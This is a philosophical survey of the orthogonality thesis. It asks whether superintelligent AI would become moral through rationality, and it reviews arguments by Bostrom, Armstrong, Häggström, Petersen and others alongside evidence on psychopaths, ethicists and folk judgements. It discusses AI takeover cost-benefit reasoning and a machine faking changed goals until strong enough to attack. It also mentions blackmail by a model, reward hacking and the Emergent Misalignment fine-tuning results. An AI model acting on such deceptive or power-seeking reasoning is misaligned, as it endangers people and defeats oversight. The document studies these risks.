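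However, Armstrong argues only that such agents are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that the thesis is easy to read as a much stronger claim, that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any set of motives. It adds that Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. This seems fair, since someone could accept everything Armstrong says and still think that most of the intelligent machines we are likely to build will be decent. Armstrong himself says that for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

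### Why an agent would keep its goals

A machine that starts out with bad goals might not choose better ones by thinking them over, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has. Suppose someone offers the killer a pill that would make him love strangers. He can see that taking it would make him stop killing people, which is a bad result by his present values, so he refuses.

Bostrom thinks most intelligent agents would have a similar reason to protect their final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later. If U is the agent's present utility function, it has reason to adopt a new one only when

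E[U | it adopts the new one] > E[U | it keeps U]

where E stands for expected utility. The same function U appears on both sides because the agent hasn't changed yet and has no other standard to apply.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example of a paperclip maximiser that considers changing its goal to preserving ecosystems. It compares how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and almost always keeps its original goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't get past this narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

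This answer is a little too quick, as Häggström later admits, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent could have a stable goal like maximising paperclips, which is part of what his opponents deny. The calculation with U has the same limitation. It shows what an agent will do if its present goals are its only standard for judging goals, and a moral realist may say that a rational agent has another standard.

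In some cases, an agent's own goals also give it good reason to change them. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become compassionate, and one that discards part of its goals because storing them takes more resources than they justify. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, concentrate on agents that change their goals to influence others. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as ours.) A machine might do this if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe its goals, and it expects the change to serve its old goals better.

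In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip within reach. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it obeys.

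Miller and colleagues call such cases counterexamples to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that almost any such combination could exist in at least one environment. They also don't support the idea that machines will improve their values by reflecting on them, since the captor could just as easily have demanded that the maximiser start hating people.

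### Binding machines with Gewirth's principle

In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, András Kornai (2014) hopes to constrain a superintelligence with Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of others. Kornai thinks no physical lock could hold one reliably enough. He estimates that people would be safe only with at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas physicists know most constants of nature to only nine or ten digits. He therefore looks to mathematics, because no machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai argues that if Gewirth's principle were a theorem about every agent that acts on purposes and reasons about them, it would bind a superintelligence too.

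His conclusion depends on a formal proof of Gewirth's argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller have since produced a computer-checked proof, but the killer can reject its premises.

Even a proof from premises an agent had to accept would not solve the whole problem. If Gewirth is right, a machine that tries to kill people contradicts itself, but it may well succeed, whereas a machine that tries to square the circle will fail. Kornai acknowledges that people act in contradiction with themselves all the time and that it does them rather little harm. He also worries that machines might not recognise human beings as agents whom Gewirth's principle protects, given how often human beings have ignored it themselves, and that any proof relies on its logical apparatus being sound.

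### Petersen's argument from learning goals

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues from principles that he thinks Bostrom already accepts. His argument depends on how hard it is to specify a goal exactly. "Maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips so flimsy they would snap, or paperclips nobody could ever use because all the people and paper are gone. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

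But it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, it must be applying some standard, and that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet people do seem to learn what is worth wanting. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think his values have changed, and for the better.

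Petersen's solution is that a mind can use coherence as its standard. Coherence is too formal to count as a goal, but an agent that looks for the best fit among its beliefs, plans and possible goals can still make a vague goal more precise. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A coherent agent's plans have to fit together over time, so it must cooperate with its future selves.
2. Software can copy and divide itself, so for an AI there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goals.
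3. As the AI directs its successors towards its goals, so its predecessors directed it towards theirs. Coherence requires it to take their goals into account in working out its own.
4. Its human designers are among its predecessors, and there is no sharp line between their goals and those of other people.
5. So it will look for goals that fit as well as possible with everyone's, and this is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

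A paperclip maximiser that reasoned this way would try to make useful paperclips, and it would want there to be people who use them.

The step from successors to predecessors seems weak. An agent has a reason to pass on its goals because doing so serves them, but this gives it no reason to serve its maker's goals. A woman who hopes that her children will take over her shop need not have taken over her father's. Petersen can reply that a machine still working out what its goal means would be foolish to ignore its designers' intentions. That is plausible, but it makes those intentions important only as evidence about the machine's goal, and it doesn't protect people the designers didn't care about.

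Petersen considers a mad scientist who wants to turn everyone into paperclips. He thinks her machine would also be unable to draw a sharp line between her goals and other people's. But a blurred line doesn't mean that the goals on both sides count equally, and a machine that served only the scientist could apparently have coherent goals. Petersen grants that a coherent Caligula seems possible.

He is not very confident in the argument, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could describe a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn about its goal, and he says we would then still be in serious trouble.

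### The argument from moral realism

Moral realists have a simpler argument. If some things are worth doing and others are not, whatever anyone thinks, then a mind vastly better than ours at discovering truths should discover which are which. We may not be able to see or touch moral truths, but we can't see or touch mathematical truths either, and we expect a superintelligence to know those. It would learn that turning people into paperclips is not worth doing, and if it were really rational, it would not do it.

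The comparison with mathematics leaves out why a machine would correct its mistakes. Whatever it wants, it has a motive to correct errors in its calculus, because they would make its factories fall down. A mistake about whether paperclips are worth making would not affect how well the factories run, so it gives the machine no such motive. To deceive or bargain with people, the machine would need to know what they think is right, but it could know this without considering whether they are correct.

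A machine might still discover moral truths because it is good at discovering truths of every kind. Häggström accepts that possibility, but says this would lead the machine to act morally only if an objectively true morality exists, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and an agent that knows it will act on it. He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three conditions hold, he concedes, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser can be expected to give up paperclips, and most of his argument about why agents keep their goals fails. He doubts that they all hold, but he doesn't dismiss the idea, because philosophers dispute each condition.

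Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that we imagine a machine's goals moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects on them. The goals could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always end up at the same point if the Tall Order is true. There may also be a middle case, in which goals tend to settle in a few places, some good and some terrible. Designers would then need to start the machine near a good one.

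### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who warn of human extinction from AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the warning as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such an AI endangers humanity, since its goals might conflict with our survival.

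Müller and Cannon argue that the premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, but at a much higher level. People can think about whether their goals are good and sometimes change them, so a mind that far surpassed us in nearly every area should be able to do this too. The premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. But a machine with only that ability may not be dangerous. Chess programs already play far better than people, yet they have no information about the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon conclude that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

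Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. People who doubt that rationality would protect human values assume that this AI could think "I should kill all humans, because that would improve my chances", but not "keeping a promise is better than breaking it". Müller and Cannon ask why it could have the first thought but not the second.

Häggström replies that the machine can go on to consider whether promises matter. But it can consider a claim without accepting it, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a false one. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", the claim about promises is false when everything else is equal. If it means "better for reducing suffering", the claim may be true, but the machine can agree and carry on with its game.

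Müller and Cannon can say that "better" has a further meaning, on which what is better matters to any rational agent, but that brings the argument back to moral realism. The people who warn of danger still seem to have a good answer to the original charge, because they can restate both premises in terms of instrumental intelligence. An AI might become good enough at getting what it wants in the real world, not just in a board game, to escape our control, and it might want something terrible. It may also be able to reflect on its goals, but that protects us only if reflection changes them.

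Dung similarly argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might be the world's best moral philosopher and still not act morally. Because the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning, a machine could give perfect answers about what it ought to do without caring about them.

One objection is that people revise their final goals after thinking about them. Dung replies that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that people don't reason themselves out of those. But hunger strikers sometimes starve to death for a cause, so other motives can override even basic drives. His stronger reply is that machines may differ from us, because engineers can fix a system's goals separately from its abilities.

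Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of some reward as it can. The designers choose the reward, and the same methods can make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles endlessly because this scored more than playing the game as intended, and they became very good at it. Dung doesn't claim that this proves the thesis. He says it is an open question whether training with just any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have, and it is unclear how far the point applies to other training methods. In a later summary of the paper, he describes most of his case as negative, since it answers objections to the thesis more than it argues for the thesis itself.

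### Values learned from human texts

Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mainly by predicting how human-written texts continue.

Heylighen's argument relies on the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which possible consequences of an action are worth considering. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. No computer could check them all. Animals cope because they notice what matters to their survival, so their knowledge and values evolved together. Language models cope by choosing plausible continuations. Heylighen thinks these are mostly decent, because most of what people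 write takes ordinary morality for granted. For example, a language model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would not suggest using human flesh.

He also thinks that a machine built to maximise a single quantity would face the frame problem again. It couldn't list everything that might get in its way, from termites to sunspots, so it could never become as intelligent as the paperclip story requires.

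The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some way to pick out what is relevant, but relevance depends on what the agent is trying to do. Chess programs also avoid checking 10⁸⁸ sequences, and they beat every human player with shortcuts that serve only to win. The killer also notices what is relevant to his plan, such as which doors lock from the outside. A paperclip machine could be dangerous without removing every possible obstacle, since people achieve a great deal without listing everything that could go wrong.

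Heylighen's point about human texts is more promising. It doesn't conflict with Bostrom's thesis or Armstrong's, which are about which agents are possible, because it is about the agents that one method of training tends to produce. If he is right, intelligent machines trained this way will usually have fairly ordinary values. That would be reassuring, but the values would come from the people who wrote the texts and from later training on people's reactions, so an equally intelligent machine that learned from something else might not have them.

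The texts are also less wholesome than Heylighen suggests, since they include war memoirs, crime novels and the works of tyrants. He accepts that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards, and that a model trying to save its user's job might think of blackmailing the user's boss. Experiments are needed to find out how often models do such things.

### What "rational, therefore safe" requires

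Kornai, Petersen and the moral realists rely on different theories, but to get from an AI's rationality to our safety, at least four things have to be true:

1. Moral requirements bind every rational agent, whatever it wants.
2. The AI is rational in the sense that matters for this.
3. When it recognises a moral requirement, this moves it strongly enough to override its other goals.
4. What morality requires of it protects human values.

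The premise that morality binds every rational agent is less secure than moral realism. Dung reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But a realist can think that an act is wrong for everyone without thinking that everyone has a reason to avoid it, as Foot did about right and wrong in 1972. The Kantian arguments would show that everyone has such a reason if they worked, but the killer seems able to resist each of them. Parfit's view that suffering gives everyone reasons is plausible and may be the best support for the premise, but subjectivists reject his view without any obvious inconsistency.

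Whether the AI would be rational in the right sense depends partly on how minds develop. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice what is morally important and learning to notice other features of the world may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, engineers might find it hard to build a generally intelligent machine that was insensitive to moral reasons. But such a machine would still be possible, and even one that noticed morally important facts could respond to them wrongly, as a torturer does with pain.

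Internalism is the claim that moral judgements move people. In the same survey, about 41% of specialists leaned towards it and 45% towards the opposing view. Many internalists hold only a qualified version, such as that moral judgements move people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that these judgements provide some motivation, which other motives can outweigh. A machine might not meet such a condition, or its desire for paperclips might outweigh its moral motivation.

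Dung argues that even unqualified internalism would give us no protection. His example is an amoralist who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives good moral advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that amoralists don't really judge that they ought to do anything, because they are only using the words as others do. They could also say that a superintelligence that told us killing was wrong and then killed us had not made a sincere moral judgement, so internalism could be true and we could still be killed.

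Some internalists could reply that a sincere moral judgement is part of understanding the moral facts, so the amoralist professor doesn't fully understand what he writes about. If so, a superintelligence that understood everything would be motivated by the moral facts. But then we can't assume that a machine superb at prediction and planning will understand those facts, since its skills may not include this kind of understanding.

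Finally, morality might not protect us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that only pleasure is good for its own sake. If this is true, a perfectly moral superintelligence might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are not very efficient at this, so we would not survive. Bostrom suggests that we might choose to give a machine nearly all the universe for this purpose and keep the Milky Way for ourselves, but a machine that did only what was best would not agree. Kornai imagines a less exotic case, in which machines decide on moral grounds to get rid of everyone except one family and start again.

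Dung and others think that if our extinction were for the best, we probably ought not to resist it. They may be right, but people who want an AI to be safe for human values usually hope for more than this. Most moral theories forbid killing everyone, so this premise seems more likely to be true than the others. It may be less likely if "human values" includes people's attachments to their own countries, religions and ways of life, since an impartial morality might give these much less weight than people do.

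Because all four claims have to be true together, someone can find each of them fairly likely and still doubt the conclusion. As an illustration, suppose we give each a probability of 0.8 and treat them as independent. The probability that all four are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

These numbers are invented, and the claims are probably not independent. If each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all four are true could be as high as 0.8, if they are always true or false together, or as low as 0.2, if no two are ever false at once. Dung thinks that moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism, which suggests that some of these claims are in tension. Also, 0.59 is not the probability of disaster, because an AI could have good values for reasons unrelated to this argument.

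### What it would take to make an AI rational

The claim that an AI is rational means different things in the structural and the substantive sense, and neither helps much with safety.

Making an AI structurally rational doesn't determine its goals, because an AI that aims to harm people can be as coherent as one that aims to help them. If an incoherent AI already aimed to harm people, making it coherent might even make things worse, because it would stop undermining its own efforts.

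If the engineers instead make the AI substantively rational, it will respond correctly to reasons, including those that other people's suffering provides. Being moved by these reasons is part of responding correctly to them, so we no longer need internalism as a separate premise. But the engineers then have to build a machine that gives the right weight to suffering, promises and people's lives, which is what we would ordinarily call giving it good values. They can't make it rational first and expect the values to follow. To find out whether they had succeeded, they would have to check how it treats people.

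Kantians will object that full coherence already includes respect for others. If one of their arguments succeeded, structural rationality would be enough to protect human values. But a machine raises the same difficulties for Korsgaard, Gewirth and Smith as the killer does.

The substantive approach might still save engineers the work of finding out which values are right, but they would have to decide what counts as evidence about values. They could reasonably hope to build a machine that finds the right values itself, just as they can build a calculator without knowing all the sums it will do. Petersen discusses a proposal of this sort, in which the machine considers many possible utility functions and assigns each a probability of being the right one. He points out that the machine needs a criterion for what makes a utility function the right one, and that nobody knows how to specify this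 criterion in detail or how the machine should update the probabilities. Engineers who can check a calculator know the rules of arithmetic, and they would need a similar standard for judging evidence about values. If they gave the machine the wrong standard, it could make no errors in reasoning and still reach a terrible conclusion.

Railton and Heylighen offer a different hope, that the training that makes machines intelligent may also tend to give them decent values. This could be true even if rationality and good values are entirely separate, and evidence about actual people and machines bears on it more than arguments about the concept of rationality do.

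### Whether cooperation would be enough

A rational machine that cared nothing for us might still leave us alone if it had more to gain by working with us. Most people can do business with strangers who don't love them. Suppose a paperclip machine expects to make 100 tonnes of paperclips by cooperating with people. If it tried to seize control, it would make 1,000 tonnes if it succeeded and none if it failed, because people would switch it off. Seizing control is worth 1,000p tonnes to it, where p is its chance of success:

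- If p is 0.05, seizing control is worth 50 tonnes, so it cooperates.
- If p is 0.3, seizing control is worth 300 tonnes, so it attacks.

The machine stops cooperating once p rises above 0.1. Similarly, Agent 3 feared prison, but a better getaway car was enough to make his attack rational. A machine's chance of success presumably grows with its abilities, so this kind of cooperation is least reliable in the most capable machines, where we need it most. Armstrong makes the general point in a footnote that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purposes.

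Miller and colleagues describe how a machine's need for cooperation might still protect us for longer. They imagine a machine dealing with a woman, Alice, who can treat it well or badly. The machine would be willing to reward her for treating it well, and it promises to do so. But once she has treated it well, it gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. Both would do better if the machine could change its own goals, in a way Alice could see, so that it wanted to keep its promises.

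A weak paperclip machine might start to care about people because its programmers would otherwise switch it off. In a story by Miller and colleagues, such a machine gives its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips, later extends its concern to all of humanity, and rewrites its code so that people can see the change is real. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is strong enough to do so.

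For this to work, people have to be able to tell whether the machine's goals have changed. If they can't, the machine would serve its original goals better by pretending to have changed them and attacking once it was strong enough. Miller and colleagues say this would have been the first choice of the machine in their story. A good reputation is only a partial substitute for changed goals, since the gain from one betrayal may be worth more than the reputation. Reputation also matters less for an agent that can alter itself, because after cheating one person it can win back other people's trust by visibly changing its goals.

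The machine also has to need us for long enough. Miller and colleagues argue that if it quickly became the most powerful agent around, it would probably not change its goals at all, because it wouldn't need to worry about how others treated it. At the other extreme, they imagine a world of many equally powerful machines competing so fiercely that none can risk doing worse than its rivals. Each would give up nearly all its original goals for ones that helped it influence the others. That might make the machines trustworthy partners for one another, but people would benefit only if they still had something to offer as partners, and in such a world they might not.

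## Evidence on reasoning ability and moral concern in people and AI systems

Railton and Heylighen hope that what makes a mind intelligent also tends to make it decent. Researchers can test this roughly by checking whether people and machines that reason well also care about others. These studies can't show whether an ideally rational killer is possible, because none will ever include one. If a psychologist found a brilliant, clear-headed murderer, Korsgaard could still argue that the murderer was making a mistake nobody had noticed. If every good reasoner turned out to be kind, the reason might be how humans evolved and grow up, which would be a poor guide to a machine with a different history.

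Evidence that good reasoners know more about morality isn't by itself evidence that they care more about it. The killer in our example could get full marks on a test of moral knowledge, because he knows what other people count as wrong.

### Whether psychopaths reason badly

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Shaun Nichols argued in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) that people with these traits are a problem for anyone who thinks that moral judgement comes from reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

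1. If moral judgement comes from reason, people whose moral judgement is defective should also have some relevant defect of reasoning.
2. Psychopaths' moral judgement is defective. Even small children think that hitting would be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Psychopaths tend not to make this distinction between moral rules and conventions.
3. Psychopaths have no relevant defect of reasoning. What they lack is normal emotion.
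4. So moral judgement doesn't come from reason alone.

In a related argument described on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Nichols imagines rational Martians whose emotions differ from ours. They probably would not share our moral norms and could appall us, but they would not be making an intellectual mistake.

Nichols can use psychopaths as evidence against rationalism only if they reason well. Zarpentine agrees that rational people without moral concern would threaten rationalism, but accepts that showing psychopaths are such people takes further argument. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that they are not, because their practical reasoning is impaired. If so, rationalists can explain psychopaths' immorality just as well as those who attribute it to missing emotions can. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that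 the evidence is compatible with rationalism.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim about impairment. In 1987 Joseph Newman and colleagues had prisoners play a card game in which the chance of losing money rose steadily, so it paid to stop early. Psychopathic prisoners played longer than the others and lost more. But when the experimenters made everyone wait five seconds between cards and look at their results so far, the difference largely disappeared. This looks more like a problem of attention than an inability to reason.

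Results like these make psychopaths a poor example of people who reason perfectly and care about nobody, but don't show that bad reasoning makes them callous. A man who plays too many cards fails to look after his own interests. That doesn't explain why he is indifferent to other people's, since plenty of impulsive people are kind. Our killer plans well and would stop playing at the right moment, so Maibom's diagnosis doesn't apply to him.

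Another reply is that feelings are part of responding to reasons. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, thinks this is the better defence and draws on work by the neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues. Some of Damasio's patients had damage to the front of the brain that dulled their emotions but left their scores on intelligence tests normal. They could discuss decisions sensibly but made ruinous choices about their own money and families. Perhaps a person without normal feelings can't respond properly to reasons, and a psychopath's coldness is a failure of reason.

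This seems plausible for the substantive sense of "rational". But accepting it means giving up the idea that someone who starts without moral concern could reason his way to it. It also requires a reason to think that the missing feelings are the ones a rational person would have, since Nichols's Martians have plenty of feelings too.

### How much psychopaths' moral judgement differs

Nichols's second premise has less support than philosophers expected. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues repeated the test of moral rules and conventions with 109 offenders, but told them in advance how many of the listed acts were moral violations. This made it harder for the offenders to hide confusion by calling everything seriously wrong. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did on the test.

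*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 27 separate samples and 4,376 people. Some of the studies measured moral judgement with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. In the others, people ranked the considerations that matter in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. These tests, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, give low scores for thinking about punishment and self-interest and high scores for appealing to general principles.

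The table gives the correlations that Marshall and colleagues found between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.

| Group of results | Samples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg's kind of test | 11 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
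| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

An overall correlation of 0.14 is small. It means that differences in psychopathy accounted for about 2% (0.14 squared) of the differences in moral judgement. Marshall and colleagues warn that the true correlation may be even smaller, because only the published studies showed a clear effect. However, their formal tests did not detect publication bias. Results also varied widely between studies.

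The dilemmas may not measure a defect. Marshall and colleagues counted being willing to sacrifice one person to save several as the psychopathic answer, but many utilitarian philosophers would give it too. Marshall and colleagues also remark that some definitions of rationality would make psychopaths more rational than other people on these questions. Only 8 of the 27 samples came from prisons, other forensic settings or psychiatric patients. The rest were students or other members of the public, few of whom can have been very psychopathic, though the type of sample made no significant difference to the results.

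Marshall and colleagues think psychopaths may understand morality well enough but not care about acting on it. Maaike Cima and colleagues had proposed this in 2010, after finding that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. In a second analysis of nine samples, people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm in their moral judgements, with a correlation of −0.26. This fits the proposal, but these people also gave less weight to fairness, authority and purity, and the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than the others.

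All of these tests used imaginary situations, and an intelligent psychopath may have learned which answers people approve of. Knowing those answers would still be a kind of moral knowledge, but a strict internalist would not count giving them as making a sincere moral judgement.

If psychopaths do know right from wrong, Nichols's argument loses a premise, but rationalists would then have to explain why people who know that an act is wrong, and can say why, are so little moved by it. They may appeal again to the defects that Maibom describes. Either way, a correlation between psychopathy and moral judgement doesn't show whether more intelligent people have more moral concern. Studies that compare psychopathy with intelligence address that question more directly, but their results have been inconsistent.

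### Whether ethicists behave better

Ethics professors make a cleaner comparison than psychopaths, who differ from other people in many ways besides how they reason. Ethics professors resemble other professors in most respects but spend far more time reasoning about right and wrong. If such reasoning made people better, we would expect ethics professors to behave better than their colleagues.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, brought together 17 measures of how ethicists and other philosophers behave, including whether they voted, paid conference fees, talked during other people's lectures and left their rubbish behind. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and philosophers in other fields broke it in 21.1% of 9,568. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points fewer violations by ethicists to 0.8 points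 more. The correlation between being an ethicist and behaving badly was 0.004.

Adding up the observations gives the most weight to the largest studies. When Schwitzgebel and Rust weighted all 17 measures equally, the figures were 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for the others, again not a significant difference. In one of the larger studies, they sent professors emails that seemed to come from students. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59%, and professors in other departments 58%, differences that could easily be due to chance.

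Ethicists did differ in their opinions. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked whether it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, and whether the person had eaten any at the last evening meal:

| | Rated eating it as bad | Had eaten it at the last evening meal |
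|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

One explanation is that moral reasoning changes what people believe but not what they do. Schwitzgebel and Rust call this the "motivationally ineffectual discovery view". Another is that people reason mainly to justify what they were going to do anyway. If so, ethicists' opinions should match their conduct unusually well, since they have more practice at moral reasoning, but on the whole the match was not unusually close.

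Ethicists' beliefs about eating meat predicted whether they ate it. Among those who thought it was bad, 27% had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of those who didn't think so. Ethicists overall ate meat no less often than other philosophers, partly because ethicists who saw nothing wrong with it ate it more often than other philosophers with the same view (52% compared with 37%). Ethicists were also more likely to report eating no mammals.

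Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes how Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported acting on them.

A later experiment partly supports the optimists. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving, then looked at receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. Some of the students also watched a video about farming, so feelings may have contributed to the change. But a moral argument does seem able to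 change what people do, at least for a while, if the topic is specific and the argument is new to them.

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, regard their findings as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has great power over moral opinions and conduct. I think they are right, but the challenge is limited. The comparison depends on ethicists having been no worse than their colleagues to begin with, and people who are troubled by their own behaviour may be drawn to the subject. The norms are mostly minor ones, such as those about library books and emails. And since nearly all professors are good at reasoning, the study compares how much people have thought about ethics more than how well they can think. These limits make it hard to infer how perfect reasoning would affect someone who wanted to kill.

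### What people mean by "rational"

Ordinary speakers seem to use "rational" in roughly the instrumentalists' sense, and "reasonable" for what moral rationalists mean by "rational". Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked people to describe someone who behaves rationally and someone who behaves reasonably. People expected both to be thoughtful, calm and intelligent, but they associated the rational person more with logic and the suppression of emotion, and the reasonable person more with kindness, honesty and fairness.

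Grossmann and colleagues found a similar difference in more than five billion words of online news. They had people sort the 100 nouns that most often followed "reasonable" and the 100 that most often followed "rational". Of the nouns that followed "reasonable", 40% had to do with circumstances or other people, compared with 4% for "rational". They found the same pattern in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian.

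People also expected reasonable and rational people to act differently. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has no say. People expected a reasonable player to share between 7% and 20% more than a rational one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate and only 190 expected a rational person to.

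In a further experiment with 1,116 people, some remembered a time when they had acted reasonably and others a time when they had acted rationally. They then played the dictator game themselves. Those who remembered acting reasonably gave away $4.28 on average, and those who remembered acting rationally gave away $3.96. The effect is small, and the second group was still fairly generous, so people don't seem to think that being rational means being selfish. When choosing agents for a negotiation or a dispute, they tended to prefer a rational one for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side.

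None of these studies asked about an end as terrible as the killer's, and people could be wrong about what rationality requires. But the results may help explain why many people find it natural to say, as Foot did in 1972, that a villain can be perfectly rational. They might be much less willing to call him reasonable, so Parfit's objection to the killer may seem more plausible to most people if we replace "irrational" with "unreasonable".

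### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Most people seem not to accept the orthogonality thesis. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 people in Britain. Participants read about a machine, and in some of the experiments about a man, then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous the machine or man would be. Those who read about a more intelligent machine expected it to be more moral.

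Some participants might have taken "intelligent" to imply wisdom, so in later experiments Myers and Everett explained that they meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were. They also separated moral competence, such as knowing people's norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help and to avoid harm. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis could expect a smarter machine to be more morally competent, but would need further information to expect it to have better motives.

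Participants expected more intelligent agents to be both more competent and more morally motivated. In an experiment with 353 people, the described level of intelligence accounted for about half of the variation in competence ratings that other factors left unexplained, and about 16% of that variation in motivation ratings. In another experiment, participants read that a breakthrough had suddenly made either a man named Tom or an AI system called OmegaAI far more intelligent. They raised their ratings of moral motivation by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom.

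This doesn't necessarily mean that participants held a theory about reason and morality. People often assume that someone with one good quality has others too, and when Myers and Everett described an agent as more moral, participants also rated it as more intelligent. When Myers and Everett asked directly what a leap in intelligence would change, participants expected the machine to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

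People's expectations matter for safety, even though they are not evidence about how machines will turn out. Someone who takes a machine's skill as a sign of good intentions may check its behaviour less carefully.

### Training a model into bad values

Researchers can change a language model's values and see whether its abilities change too, a test that nobody could run on people.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on about 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples was about ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Some of its answers recommended that AI systems enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice.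 About 20% of its answers to eight questions they had selected were of this kind, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

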